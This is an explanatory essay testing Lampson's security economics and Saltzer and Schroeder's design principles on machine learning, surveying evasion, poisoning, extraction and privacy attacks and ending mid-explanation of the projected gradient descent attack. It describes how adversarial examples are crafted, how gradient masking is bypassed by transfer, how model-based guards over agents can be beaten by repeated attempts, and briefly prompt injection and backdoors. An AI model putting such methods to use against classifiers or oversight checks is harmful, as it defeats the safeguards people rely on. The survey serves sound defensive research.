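# Is securing machine learning different in kind from classical computer security? Lampson's cost and probability rule applied to learned systems

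## Lampson's account of practical security, and what a learned system changes

Computer security protects computers, and the information and money they handle, from people who would misuse them. For most of the field's history, this meant protecting programs whose behaviour a programmer had written out line by line. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples and run a training procedure over them, which produces a model whose behaviour nobody wrote out. Spam filters, face recognisers and chatbots are learned systems of this kind. Attackers target them just as they target ordinary programs, and researchers disagree about how much of the older thinking about security still applies.

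Butler Lampson, one of the founders of computer security, put that older thinking plainly in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000). He wanted to explain why, after thirty years of research, almost every system in service was easy to break into. He gave economic reasons. Security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, the damage had so far been small, and people had learned from experience how little protection they could get away with. Lampson revised the paper in 2004, and the argument below follows the revision except where the two versions differ.

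### Value, locks and punishment

Lampson starts with houses and shops, which are not secure by any absolute standard. Breaking into a house is easy, and forging a credit card takes little technology. People accept this because physical security depends on the value of what a thief could take, the locks in his way, and the punishment he risks. Punishment is the main deterrent. Police catch enough burglars to make burglary a poor career, and a lock only has to put off the casual intruder.

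Much better locks exist. Banks have spent a century learning how to build safe deposit boxes out of steel, concrete, time locks and alarms, and even a determined thief will struggle with one. Almost nobody keeps a winter coat there. The boxes cost money and are awkward to visit, so people reserve them for things they seldom need and could hardly replace. From this Lampson, in the revised *Computer Security in the Real World*, draws his rule: spend on protection only while it costs less than the risk it removes, where risk is the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. For a single protective measure, the condition for buying is:

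cost of the measure < (reduction in the probability of loss) × (cost of recovery)

Suppose a firm would spend $200,000 recovering from a break-in and has a 2% chance of suffering one in any year, so its risk is $4,000 a year. The firm should pay up to $2,000 a year for a measure that halves the probability. A second measure that halves it again is worth only $1,000 a year, and a perfect defence, bought with no other measures in place, would be worth at most $4,000 a year. Perfect security is usually a bad purchase because removing the last of the probability reduces the risk very little and tends to cost the most.

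Lampson misstates the rule in one sentence of the paper, writing that "when the risk is less than the cost of recovering" it is better to accept the risk than to pay for more security. The risk is the cost of recovering multiplied by a probability, so it can never exceed that cost, and a firm that took the sentence literally would never pay for more security. The risk should be compared with the cost of protection, as Lampson does when he introduces the idea a few lines earlier. The error is in both the 2000 version and the revision.

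The attacker does a parallel sum. An attack pays when:

gain > (probability of punishment) × (cost of punishment)

Suppose a conviction would cost a thief the equivalent of $100,000 and police catch one thief in ten. The expected punishment is $10,000, so a $5,000 haul is not worth the risk. If police catch only one in fifty, the expected punishment drops to $2,000 and the same haul becomes attractive. Unlike the chance of a flood, the firm's 2% depends on this calculation. It is small because most thieves have decided that stealing would lose them more than they gain. If the thief's odds of being caught change, the firm's probability changes too, even though nothing about the firm is different.

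Networks make punishment a weaker deterrent. Lampson points out that anyone on the Internet can try to attack any connected machine, and that one infected computer can infect many others within seconds. In national security, which dominated early research, there are no courts to punish the attacker, so defenders have to rely entirely on prevention. He blames that history, along with the near-perfection of cryptography, for the belief that computer security ought to be perfect. He argues that software is too complicated for perfect security, and that security gets in the way of what people bought the computer to do. He mentions one large company that had left the administrator password blank on more than half of its database servers.

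Lampson's evidence that such neglect was mostly rational came from security vendors, who found that people complained about weak protection but declined to pay for more. This suggested to him that weak protection was not costing them much. That inference depends on customers knowing their own losses, and Lampson (2009) conceded that organisations do not know the important parameters.

### Policy, mechanism and assurance

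Lampson's rule sets a budget for security. To show what the budget is spent on, he divides a secure system into three aspects, each with a plainer name from ordinary engineering. The *policy* is the specification, which states what the system is supposed to do. The *mechanism* is the implementation, or how the system does it. *Assurance* is correctness, or whether the system really works.

Policies cover secrecy (who may read information), integrity (how information may change and who may use resources), availability (prompt access for those entitled to it) and accountability (knowing who has had access). A policy that only authorised employees may see a company's confidential files is too vague for a machine to enforce until somebody lists the files and the employees. Lampson remarks that one person's policy is another's mechanism, since these lists can be seen as either a more detailed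 policy or the beginning of an implementation.

The standard mechanism is a component Lampson calls the guard, also called a reference monitor. When a program asks to read a file, the guard establishes who is asking, checks whether that person or program may perform this operation on this file, and records the decision in a log for auditors. Designers keep the guard separate from the file system so that it stays simple enough to get right. The drawback, which Lampson describes in the 2000 version, is that the guard must generally decide based on who is asking, which operation they want and perhaps its parameters, and cannot control how well the operation is carried out. If the file system's own "read" operation corrupted the data, the system would be insecure even if the guard were flawless. The same limit applies to a learned component. A guard can control who may submit photographs to a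 face recogniser, but it cannot control whether the recogniser names the right face.

Lampson thinks security fails at assurance. Software with thousands of bugs can still satisfy many users, because ordinary use reaches very few of a system's possible states, but attackers look for the others. To keep the problem manageable, engineers try to identify the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and settings on which the system's security depends. In Lampson's example, an office network's only policy is that machines may browse the web but use no other Internet service, so the trusted base is just the firewall. If the office also bans running downloaded software, the browser and its settings join the trusted base. Perfect security would require every component to have a specification strong enough to enforce the policy, and to meet it every time. Hardly anyone has attempted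 this. Instead, people keep the trusted base as small as they can and add redundant layers, hoping that an attacker will not find a hole in all of them at once.

According to Lampson's later *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), the code that produces an answer need not be reliable if whoever receives the answer can easily check it and has a backup procedure for when the check fails. Such code can stay out of the trusted base. The Internet moves data this way over links that lose and garble packets, by attaching a checksum to each message and resending it if something goes wrong. A machine learning model that proposes a delivery timetable could qualify, since a short program can confirm that no driver is in two places at once. The condition is mostly not met when a model decides whose face is at the door, because the only easy check is another look at the face.

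For the defences themselves Lampson lists five strategies, from the crudest to the most forgiving:

- *Isolate*: keep everybody out. This is the safest and rarely practical, since it also cuts the system off from everything useful.
- *Exclude*: keep the bad guys out, as firewalls do.
- *Restrict*: let them in but stop them doing damage, as a sandbox does by limiting which resources a program can touch.
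- *Recover*: undo the damage, for instance from backups.
- *Punish*: catch the attackers and prosecute them, which depends on auditing and police.

Lampson added "recover" in 2004; the 2000 version doesn't include it. The addition fits the rule well, because backups lower the cost of recovery without changing the probability of a loss. If they cut the invented firm's bill from $200,000 to $50,000, the risk falls from $4,000 to $1,000 a year, so the backups are worth up to $3,000 a year. Lampson notes that backups don't protect secrecy, because they can't make leaked information secret again. He regards detection and punishment as the main instrument of practical security and thinks the field relies too heavily on prevention.

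He also sorts the weaknesses that all these strategies have to cover into three kinds: buggy or hostile programs, bad agents who give bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and attackers who tap or forge communications. A gullible program has no bug in the usual sense, but it follows instructions from the wrong party, and the trick can cascade when one gullible program instructs another. Lampson advised that any program that might receive instructions from a bad agent should be prudent or even paranoid. Twenty years later, his description closely fits prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

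### How training works, and what it assumes

A model that sorts photographs of road signs is a very long formula that takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a score for each kind of sign. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them, which start out random, so the first scores are useless. Engineers assemble a training set of photographs labeled with the right answers. The training program computes the model's scores for a handful of photographs and then computes a *loss*, a single number that is large when the scores are far from the right answers. For every parameter, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next handful. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the parameters, measure the error rate on a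 separate test set not used in training, and deploy the model.

The model learns to recognize a stop sign from example photographs instead of a definition, which works only if the photographs it processes in service resemble those in the training set. According to the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), most work in the field has assumed that training and test examples are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each example arises separately from the others and all of them come from the same source. The measured error rate predicts how often the model will err in service only while that assumption holds.

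A model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, however well it learned. Nicolas Papernot's 2018 keynote, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, asked whether machine learning could escape the arms race implied by Lampson's logic. It describes a medical insurer's model that classifies applicants as at high risk of cancer, at high risk of diabetes, or at low risk. The records of a patient who is merely short-sighted fit none of these classes, but a model trained in the usual way must still choose one. Papernot used the case to show that engineers were expecting correct outputs on inputs that no one had confirmed were suitable for the model.

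Attackers supply such inputs on purpose. The most common method breaks the "identically distributed" half of the assumption. It resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to lower it. The attacker keeps the changes small enough that a person would still recognise the sign.

An attacker can break the "independent" half without altering any pictures, and Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates the effect. Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and an attacker may submit 10,000 pictures. He submits ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, then submits that same picture 9,950 more times. The classifier has then made 9,951 mistakes, including the first, for an error rate of 99.51%. Training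 a more accurate classifier helps little. Keeping the error rate under attack down to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in ten thousand, and a longer deployment would require an even lower one.

Goodfellow offers this calculation as a toy example, not an experimental result. It assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, and that the attacker can tell when he has succeeded and faces no penalty for failing. The last assumption sets Lampson's punishment term to zero. Goodfellow compares two settings where the same error rate gives very different protection. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses to fool the face recogniser at a guarded entrance may be arrested on his first failure, so he gets few tries. Someone probing a detector of faked images can keep uploading candidates from anonymous accounts, and needs only one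 to get through.

So it is a mistake to use a model's test-set error rate, such as the 2% from its evaluation, as the probability in Lampson's rule. The same mistake is possible with ordinary software. One user in a million may hit a bug by accident, but an attacker can trigger it every time, which is what Lampson meant about happy users and thousands of bugs. The gap between average behaviour and behaviour under attack is wide in machine learning, but it already existed in ordinary software.

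### Four kinds of attack

Altering inputs is the most studied attack on learned systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such attacks evasion attacks and the altered inputs adversarial examples. Known cases include altered stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs. Evasion attacks happen after deployment and, in Lampson's terms, are failures of integrity.

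Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or modifies training examples to change what the model learns. He may want it to fail generally, to fail on a few chosen inputs, or to behave well until it encounters a pattern he has planted. The trusted computing base is everything on which security depends, so it must now include the training data, which was not a concern for Lampson's office network. Vassilev and colleagues observe that usually no single organisation controls all the training data for the large models behind chatbots, and many collections are just lists of links to files on other people's servers.

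The remaining two kinds are breaches of secrecy. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a deployed model and uses the replies to learn about its design and parameters, sometimes well enough to build a working copy. The copy has commercial value, and the attacker can also search it for mistakes in private, then arrive at the guarded entrance with glasses that he already has reason to think will work. Attacks on the training data target the people whose records went into the model. An attacker might establish that a given patient's file was in the training set, or reconstruct part of what it contained. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, since the information leaks through the finished model's answers.

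None of the four replaces the conventional ways of breaking into a computer. A model runs on hardware and under an operating system, and Papernot notes that it can only be as secure as the system hosting it. A processor that leaks information while it computes will expose the data however carefully engineers trained the model. A system's security can also depend on a model. If a network relies on a learned detector to spot intrusions, whoever can fool the detector may be able to bring down the network.

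### What would count as a difference in kind

Securing machine learning would differ in kind from classical security only if one of Lampson's concepts failed outright. This would happen if nobody could state the policy, no mechanism could enforce it, no amount of money could buy assurance, or the terms of the rule (cost, loss, probability) lost their meaning. If protecting a model takes ten times the money, or attacking it takes a tenth of the effort, the difference is one of degree, because Lampson's inequality still gives an answer, though perhaps an unwelcome one.

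This comparison needs ordinary software as a control, because ordinary software also fails most of these tests when they are stated loosely. Policy is the clearest case. Úlfar Erlingsson, a security researcher at Google, concluded from Lampson's three headings that defining the right policy is the key obstacle to secure software of any sort. Developers hate writing full specifications and get them wrong when forced to. In *Data-driven Software Security*, Erlingsson (2016) proposed deriving the policy from records of what a program has done in the past. The Solitaire game in Windows, for example, includes networking code that it never uses, so a monitor could forbid it to use the network. If conventional engineers were already deriving policies from data, the lack of a written policy cannot by itself set machine learning apart. A policy that nobody could write, even with unlimited patience,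 might do so. "Recognise stop signs" seems to be one, since people resort to training precisely where they cannot write the rule. Narrower policies can still be written, such as a requirement that a sticker covering a twentieth of the sign should leave the answer unchanged.

Enforcement depends on whether something simpler than the model can check the model's work. If so, a guard or a checking program works as it does in classical systems, and the model stays outside the trusted base. But if the only adequate check is another learned system, the guard has the same weaknesses as the model it guards. Lampson's reason for keeping the guard separate, that a simple component is easier to get right, then no longer applies.

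Vassilev and colleagues contrast assurance in machine learning with assurance in cryptography. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, whereas the widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. That is a real weakness, but cryptography is an unusually high standard. Operating systems and web browsers mostly have no security proofs either, and Lampson took it for granted that people would live without them. Vassilev and colleagues say that testing before release can still push the difficulty of an attack above the "threshold of effort or capability" of those who might try it, which is what Lampson said locks were for. The lack of proofs is therefore a difference of degree. Machine learning would differ in kind only if no amount of testing could justify any confidence about the next attack.

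The rule's terms need similar care, because a number can be unknown and still be meaningful. If the invented firm doesn't know whether its yearly probability is 2% or 20%, it has a measurement problem that firms had long before they bought any models. The rule would break down if there were no probability to estimate, for example because one published technique could break every system of a given type overnight and no past record helped predict when. It would also break down if recovery were impossible. A company can replace a stolen laptop and restore a wiped disk, but it is much less clear whether it can remove the effect of a poisoned example from a trained model, or what that would cost.

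## Ten classical design principles tested on machine learning

Papernot, then at Google Brain, gave his keynote at a workshop on security and AI in October 2018. He used "arms race" to mean that defenders have to keep reassessing the cost of protection and recovery, and he asked whether learned systems reduce the need to do so.

He took the economics from Lampson but shortened it. In his paraphrase, security raises the threshold for a successful attack to balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from one. This leaves out punishment and the probability of loss. Without the probability, the invented firm's ceiling on yearly protection spending would rise from $4,000 to $200,000. Without punishment, the only way to make attacks rarer is to make them harder, so the question comes close to assuming an arms race.

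Papernot made the comparison systematic by going through ten principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight as guides because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and added two from physical security that they thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers. They treated a violation of any principle as a warning that the design deserved a second look. Ordinary software violates several. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Smith checked which principles had survived in practice, and his findings provide a baseline for comparison with machine learning. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, including Papernot, had already applied the same ten principles to two methods for keeping training data private in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine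 Learning Systems* (2017).

### Deciding what to let through

*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because its errors are easier to notice. When a mechanism for granting permission is faulty, it tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed. Papernot's simplest counterpart is to withhold a prediction when the model's confidence is low. For a model that keeps learning after deployment, he suggests that the defender train a candidate model on each new batch of data, compare it with the current model on held-out data, and discard both the candidate and the batch if performance has changed too much.

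An attacker can adapt to either check, by aiming above the confidence threshold or by poisoning the data in small steps. Papernot claims only that this takes the attacker more effort. Confidence is also a poor guide because an attacker can usually raise it, and because a high score means only that the model found little support for the other classes it knows, which can happen even when it has never encountered anything like the input. Papernot proposes looking for support in the training data instead. The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors method finds the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new input, and accepts the prediction if their labels agree. But the network learned those representations too, so an attacker can try to fool this check as well. Fail-safe defaults therefore apply only partly to machine learning. Engineers can make refusal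 the default, but a successful adversarial example passes the check without raising an alarm.

*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object, which in turn requires a foolproof way to identify who is asking. Papernot applies it to the model, its predictions and the data that goes into it. Many prediction services, like search engines, barely authenticate their users, so checking who is asking gives little protection. He therefore wants "admission control", in which the system runs the model in a sandbox and examines the input together with the output before releasing an answer. To do this, the system has to judge whether, for example, a picture resembles the ones the model learned from, which it can't look up in a list the way it could look up an employee's permission to read a file.

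Complete mediation also partly applies to machine learning, though conventional systems don't follow it much better. Smith considers the principle obsolete in modern networks, where firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products share the decisions about what to allow, and no single device has enough information to make them all.

It has become more useful since 2018 because models have begun to act. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser or an email account. A guard can check each call without judging the text that led to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) classes every credible action-level defence as a reference monitor at the boundary between the agent and its tools. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic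 Computing* that this boundary can be hard to find. A browser agent may work through clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can write a sensible policy about keystrokes. They also warn against using a model as the guard, because if it correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers will exploit the remaining 1%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

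*Least privilege* gives each program and user only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from a mistake. Papernot suggests that a system could lose access to its training data once training is over. The company running a model could also use homomorphic encryption to compute on customers' data without being able to read it. These are familiar access controls, and the principle applies to them fully. It does not cover whatever the model's parameters retain of the training data after access to the records is removed. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should also apply the principle to agents, which need different privileges for each request because the job changes.

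*Separation of privilege*, like complete mediation, applies only in part to machine learning. It requires two keys, held apart, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. Papernot's main example is federated learning, in which many participants each compute an update to a shared model from their own data and send in only the update. He also suggests combining models trained on independent supplies of data, as a defence against poisoning. Federated learning spreads the data among many holders but does not require two of them to agree before anything happens. Combining independently trained models comes closer to a second key, if most of the models must agree on an answer. Abadi and colleagues had found the principle difficult to apply to private training, except perhaps in an outer layer of protection.

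### Simplicity, secrecy and sharing

*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal the flaws that open unwanted access paths, so somebody has to inspect the software line by line, which is feasible only if the software is small. This kind of inspection does not work for a neural network, even though its program may be short, because the network's behaviour depends on parameters that nobody wrote. Protection is also hard to build as a separate part. Papernot traces many weaknesses to the training methods, so fixing them means changing those methods. Abadi and colleagues describe adding privacy noise to the standard training algorithm as "open-heart surgery".

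Simplicity still helps when choosing among defences. Papernot says that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, can outperform many elaborate schemes if researchers get the details right. Mohaisen and Chen (2019) point out in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* that engineers who build a learning algorithm into hardware for speed will have to replace the hardware if the algorithm proves insecure. This makes recovery more expensive, a cost that belongs in Lampson's rule. Economy of mechanism is also meant to let people check a system by reading it. That hardly works for models, though Smith found no market for simplicity in conventional software either.

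*Open design* means that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A lock maker can publish how a lock works while the owner keeps the key. Machine-learning defenders have tried hiding the model, but Papernot thinks this gains them little. Insiders can leak the model, and people who own a device containing it can take the device apart. An attacker who can't get the model in these ways can copy it by extraction and search the copy for adversarial examples. These often fool the original too, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

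Defenders can also hide the gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would raise or lower the loss. Attackers use them to choose which changes to make. Some defences make the gradients useless to attackers without fixing the model's mistakes, which is called gradient masking. An attacker gets around it by computing the attack on a different model with intact gradients, then using the result on the protected one. Papernot gives the example of a model hardened by adversarial training, where adversarial examples computed on another model raised the loss more than examples computed on the model itself. Defences for image classifiers have a long record of failing against adaptive attacks.

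Keeping a model's parameters secret still provides some protection. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that publishing them allows strictly stronger attacks, because the attacker can calculate exact gradients instead of estimating them from many queries. The designers they observed preferred to keep their systems obscure. This is compatible with Papernot's view if secrecy merely makes attacks harder. But a model has no separate key, a small secret that the owner can change after a leak, because its parameters are both the mechanism and the secret. The warning against relying on secrecy therefore applies in full, but the advice to publish is safe only where the protection would survive publication, as it does with differential privacy.

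*Least common mechanism* is the principle that designers should minimise the machinery users share, because information can leak between users through it and because it has to satisfy them all. Papernot suggests varying the protection with the level of trust. A developer could screen training data from the Internet but not data from a trusted supplier, or answer strangers with a robust, expensive model and trusted users with a cheaper one. This saves money but leaves most of the sharing in place, since a model's value comes from pooling many people's data. People could avoid sharing a privacy mechanism by each adding noise to their own data, but Abadi and colleagues note that the noise required can make the results much less useful. The principle therefore hardly carries over to machine learning. Conventional software does differ here, since according to Smith, cheap hardware had led its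 designers to follow the principle by default by 2012.

*Psychological acceptability* means that people find protection easy to use correctly and that it matches their own idea of what they are protecting. Papernot cites PATE, a privacy method that divides sensitive records among many models and has them vote. Abadi and colleagues say that nobody needs advanced training to accept that if 100 independently trained models classify a picture as a cat, the answer probably does not depend on any one training picture. The principle is no less relevant to machine learning, and engineers may well neglect it there as they did with passwords, which Smith says fail it.

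### The attacker's effort and the defender's records

The *work factor* principle is to compare the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. They doubted that the principle would help much with computers, because attackers usually must find an implementation error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes.

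It suits learned systems rather better, because attackers search for adversarial examples systematically and a defender can count the queries. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. The researchers recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This lockout would end the repeated guessing in Goodfellow's example, unless the attacker could open another account. But the query count covers only known methods of attack, and a better search algorithm would reduce it.

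Papernot complained that recent research had ignored attackers' costs, probably because so much of it was about image classifiers, where changing the input is almost free. A defence can be pointless if attackers have a cheap way around it. For example, websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors, but making the puzzles harder for models achieves little when people will solve them cheaply.

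In 2018 Papernot also thought that whoever moves second usually has the advantage. A model's owner may train it to respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, as a watermark for recognising stolen copies, and a thief can then try to remove that response. With a backdoor, the attacker plants the response and the defender tries to remove it. Papernot judged that removing such a response was often easier than planting one robustly, which favoured the thief in the case of watermarks and the defender in the case of backdoors.

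*Compromise recording* means keeping a reliable record of break-ins, sometimes in place of more elaborate prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can reach the papers, but he wrecks the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They doubted that the principle would work as well on computers, because an intruder causes no physical damage and can tamper with the log. Smith reports that practitioners have since embraced logging.

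Even with a complete log, the owner of a learned system may not know whether anything went wrong. Papernot explains that little theory connects a model's behaviour on new inputs to its training, so it is difficult to trace a bad prediction to the training examples behind it. Influence functions, which estimate how much each example contributed, are one way to try. Some attacks might show up in the log. For example, a burst of queries that match or nearly match training records suggests that someone is trying to find out whose data was in the training set. But Papernot saw no clear way to distinguish the reconnaissance that precedes model extraction from ordinary use.

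Defenders can therefore keep records of a learned system as they would of a classical one, but they mostly cannot recognise a compromise in those records. This also weakens the deterrent Lampson relied on, because a victim who never notices a theft cannot report it. Even basic records are often missing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists insufficient logging among the familiar systems problems behind many practical failures of language models.

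### Voting models and mixed operating systems

Papernot claimed one important difference between learned and conventional systems. In his view, engineers can make a learned system more secure by combining several models, for instance by having them vote to make the prediction private, while combining computers that run different operating systems adds complexity and generally makes a network less secure.

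Lampson had considered diversity in conventional systems, in reply to people who blamed security problems on the dominance of one kind of PC. He agreed that vandals get more impressive results when most machines share flaws. But he argued that an organisation that installs several different systems will probably give them all access to the same critical data, so a targeted attacker needs a flaw in only one of them.

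The arithmetic depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one of three systems, and that the three chances are independent. If each system gives access to the same files, he needs only one success:

1 − (0.9)³ = 27.1%

If the three systems vote, he has to defeat at least two:

3 × (0.1)² × 0.9 + (0.1)³ = 2.8%

A single system would have left him with 10%. The calculation does not depend on whether the systems learned their behaviour or a programmer wrote it. Saltzer and Schroeder already listed redundant circuits and programmed cross-checks among security techniques, and their two-key principle follows the same logic. Conversely, a company would have Lampson's problem if it gave three different models access to the same confidential records and let customers query any of them.

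Voting protects the correctness of an answer, but it does not by itself keep data secret, because a thief need only break into one machine that holds a full copy. PATE protects privacy by giving each model a separate share of the records, so that one record can affect only one vote. Abadi and colleagues explain that an attacker who could inspect the voting models might still recover private data from them. PATE therefore uses the votes to train another model on data that is not sensitive, and releases only that model.

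The independence assumption is also doubtful for adversarial examples. Attacks transfer between models because the models share mistakes, as Papernot himself stresses in discussing open design. If three models always failed on the same inputs, voting would leave the attacker's 10% chance of success unchanged. Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several models to check one another, but they list as an open question whether this increases the attacker's work.

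The remaining difference that Papernot identifies is mainly one of cost, which is a difference of degree. Training another classifier is much cheaper than writing another operating system, and a short program can count the labels that classifiers produce, so voting is cheaper to set up with classifiers.

### Inside a deployed system

Combining models can also introduce the complexity that Papernot associated with mixed operating systems. Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to the deployed systems they attacked. The vulnerabilities they found were often in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. One model would fail to stop an invalid input, and later models would then act on data they could not handle. Improving each model's accuracy did not fix this. The team report general lessons without naming the product or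 giving success rates, so outsiders cannot check how common each problem was.

They concluded that the small pixel changes most researchers study were not a significant concern for such systems. Most relevant attackers cannot alter the pixels that reach the model, and those who can have no reason to keep the changes small. Physical attacks were possible but less dependable. On video, an object designed to fool the model did so in only some frames, so they suggested treating inconsistency between frames as a sign of attack.

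Several of the findings go beyond the ten principles. Conventional programs filter out invalid input, for example by stripping certain characters from a web form before it reaches a database. For many learned systems, nobody can say exactly what a valid input is. A car's vision system ought to ignore a picture of a road sign projected onto the road, but the standard image collections do not label projected objects separately from real ones. Models trained to do the filtering were brittle and might themselves be open to adversarial examples.

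In the systems the team examined, models were also harder to patch quickly than ordinary software, because other code often expected their outputs to follow a particular distribution. Where a system processed stored outputs, engineers had to keep the old model running beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated, so known vulnerabilities could persist for long periods. The delay raises the cost of recovery in Lampson's rule and gives attackers more time. The team found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and surround it with defences that engineers could update quickly. They also called for a shared database of failures, like CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

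They do not claim that any of this makes machine learning unique. They note that conventional security researchers also deal with unpredictable bugs and large bodies of code that are hard to interpret.

### Why code coverage fails

Software engineers usually look for flaws before release by testing, and they measure how thorough their tests are by *coverage*. The simplest version is the share of a program's lines that ran during the tests. Suppose a payroll program has special instructions for employees who leave in the middle of a month. If no test includes such an employee, those lines never run, and coverage stays below 100%. Full coverage would not prove the program correct, but anything less means that some lines are untested.

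Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. As Papernot explains, most of the computation is matrix operations, and a single input will probably run all of the program's lines. One photograph of a stop sign could give complete coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network treats any other photograph, because line coverage doesn't measure the parameters, which contain what the network has learned.

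One proposed substitute counts how many of the network's neurons, its small computing units, have responded above a threshold during testing. Papernot objects that the learned logic depends on complex combinations of neurons, so tests could activate every neuron separately and still miss the combinations that matter. A later proposal treats the responses of a whole layer as one list of numbers and measures how far each new list lies from those already recorded. Tests score higher when they put the network into unfamiliar states, but nobody knows how many such states a tester should expect.

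Testers also need to cover the valid inputs, and a more basic problem for learned systems is that these can be hard to define. Anyone can define the set of all possible grids of pixel values, but almost none of those grids look like photographs of anything, and nobody can write down which ones do. Formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its requirements, needs a description of the valid inputs and a precise policy. Papernot could point to differential privacy as a policy for privacy, but for integrity he could only say that a model should do its intended task correctly and do nothing else, which nobody knew how to state formally.

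He wondered whether machine learning might eventually do better than conventional software, because so much of it is already expressed as mathematics. Cryptographers made rapid progress once they formally defined the attacker's goals and abilities. He noted that machine learning lacked a precise bound on how far performance in deployment can differ from performance in training.

### Aligning security with generalization

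Papernot ended by conjecturing that any systematic solution, if one exists, must align security with the goals of machine learning, above all *generalization*, which means performing well on data the model did not train on. He recommended looking for defences that also improve the model's performance on its task.

His evidence came from privacy. A model that depends heavily on one person's record may reveal that record, and it has probably also learned something that doesn't apply to anyone else. Reducing that dependence can help with both problems. In later work on PATE, Papernot and his collaborators released the voting models' answer only when the consensus was very strong. Those answers were more often correct, which made the final model more accurate. They also leaked less private information, because a single model was very unlikely to change the result.

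This is the most promising part of his answer to the question about the arms race. Lampson thought people bought little security because it gets in the way of other things they want. If a defence also improved accuracy, developers would have a reason to adopt it even when they thought an attack unlikely, and the cost of protection in Lampson's rule would fall. Differential privacy also limits what future attacks can learn about any one record, so the model's owner has less need to reassess the defence each time someone publishes a new attack.

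The evidence does not apply to the other kinds of attack. Privacy and generalization are connected because both suffer when a model memorises individual records, but an adversarial example can fool a model that has memorised nothing. Papernot left open how robustness relates to generalization, and whether one framework could cover attacks both during training and after deployment. He also observed that researchers had defined robustness mainly through small changes to pixels, a definition that makes sense only for images. If making a classifier robust reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures, its developers would again have to sacrifice something else they wanted in exchange for security.

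## Image classifiers: a decade of defences and attacks

Making a classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Researchers were able to measure the loss because most of them adopted the same policy, that the classifier should still give the right answer if an attacker changes no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. Few problems in machine-learning security have a policy this easy to write down, and researchers have built hundreds of models to meet it.

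### How an attacker chooses the pixels

Write x for a picture, as a list of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and y for its correct label. The model is f, and L is its loss. The attacker looks for a list of changes, δ, that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in either direction

The limit ε is part of the threat model. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set it to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

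A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, shows why such small changes are enough. Take a picture of three pixels, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and weights of 2, −3 and 1. The classifier answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero:

2(0.5) − 3(0.3) + 1(0.1) = 0.2

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.05. He lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight:

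2(0.45) − 3(0.35) + 1(0.05) = −0.1

The classifier no longer detects the stop sign, because the total fell by 0.3. That drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.05 × 6), and the sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight had an absolute value of only 0.01, changes of 8/255 in the right directions would move the total by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

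A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient does the same job near any given picture. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

new x = Proj(x + α × sign of the gradient of L at x)

The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. "Proj" then trims any change larger than ε back to ε. The attacker recalculates the gradient at the new picture and repeats both steps.

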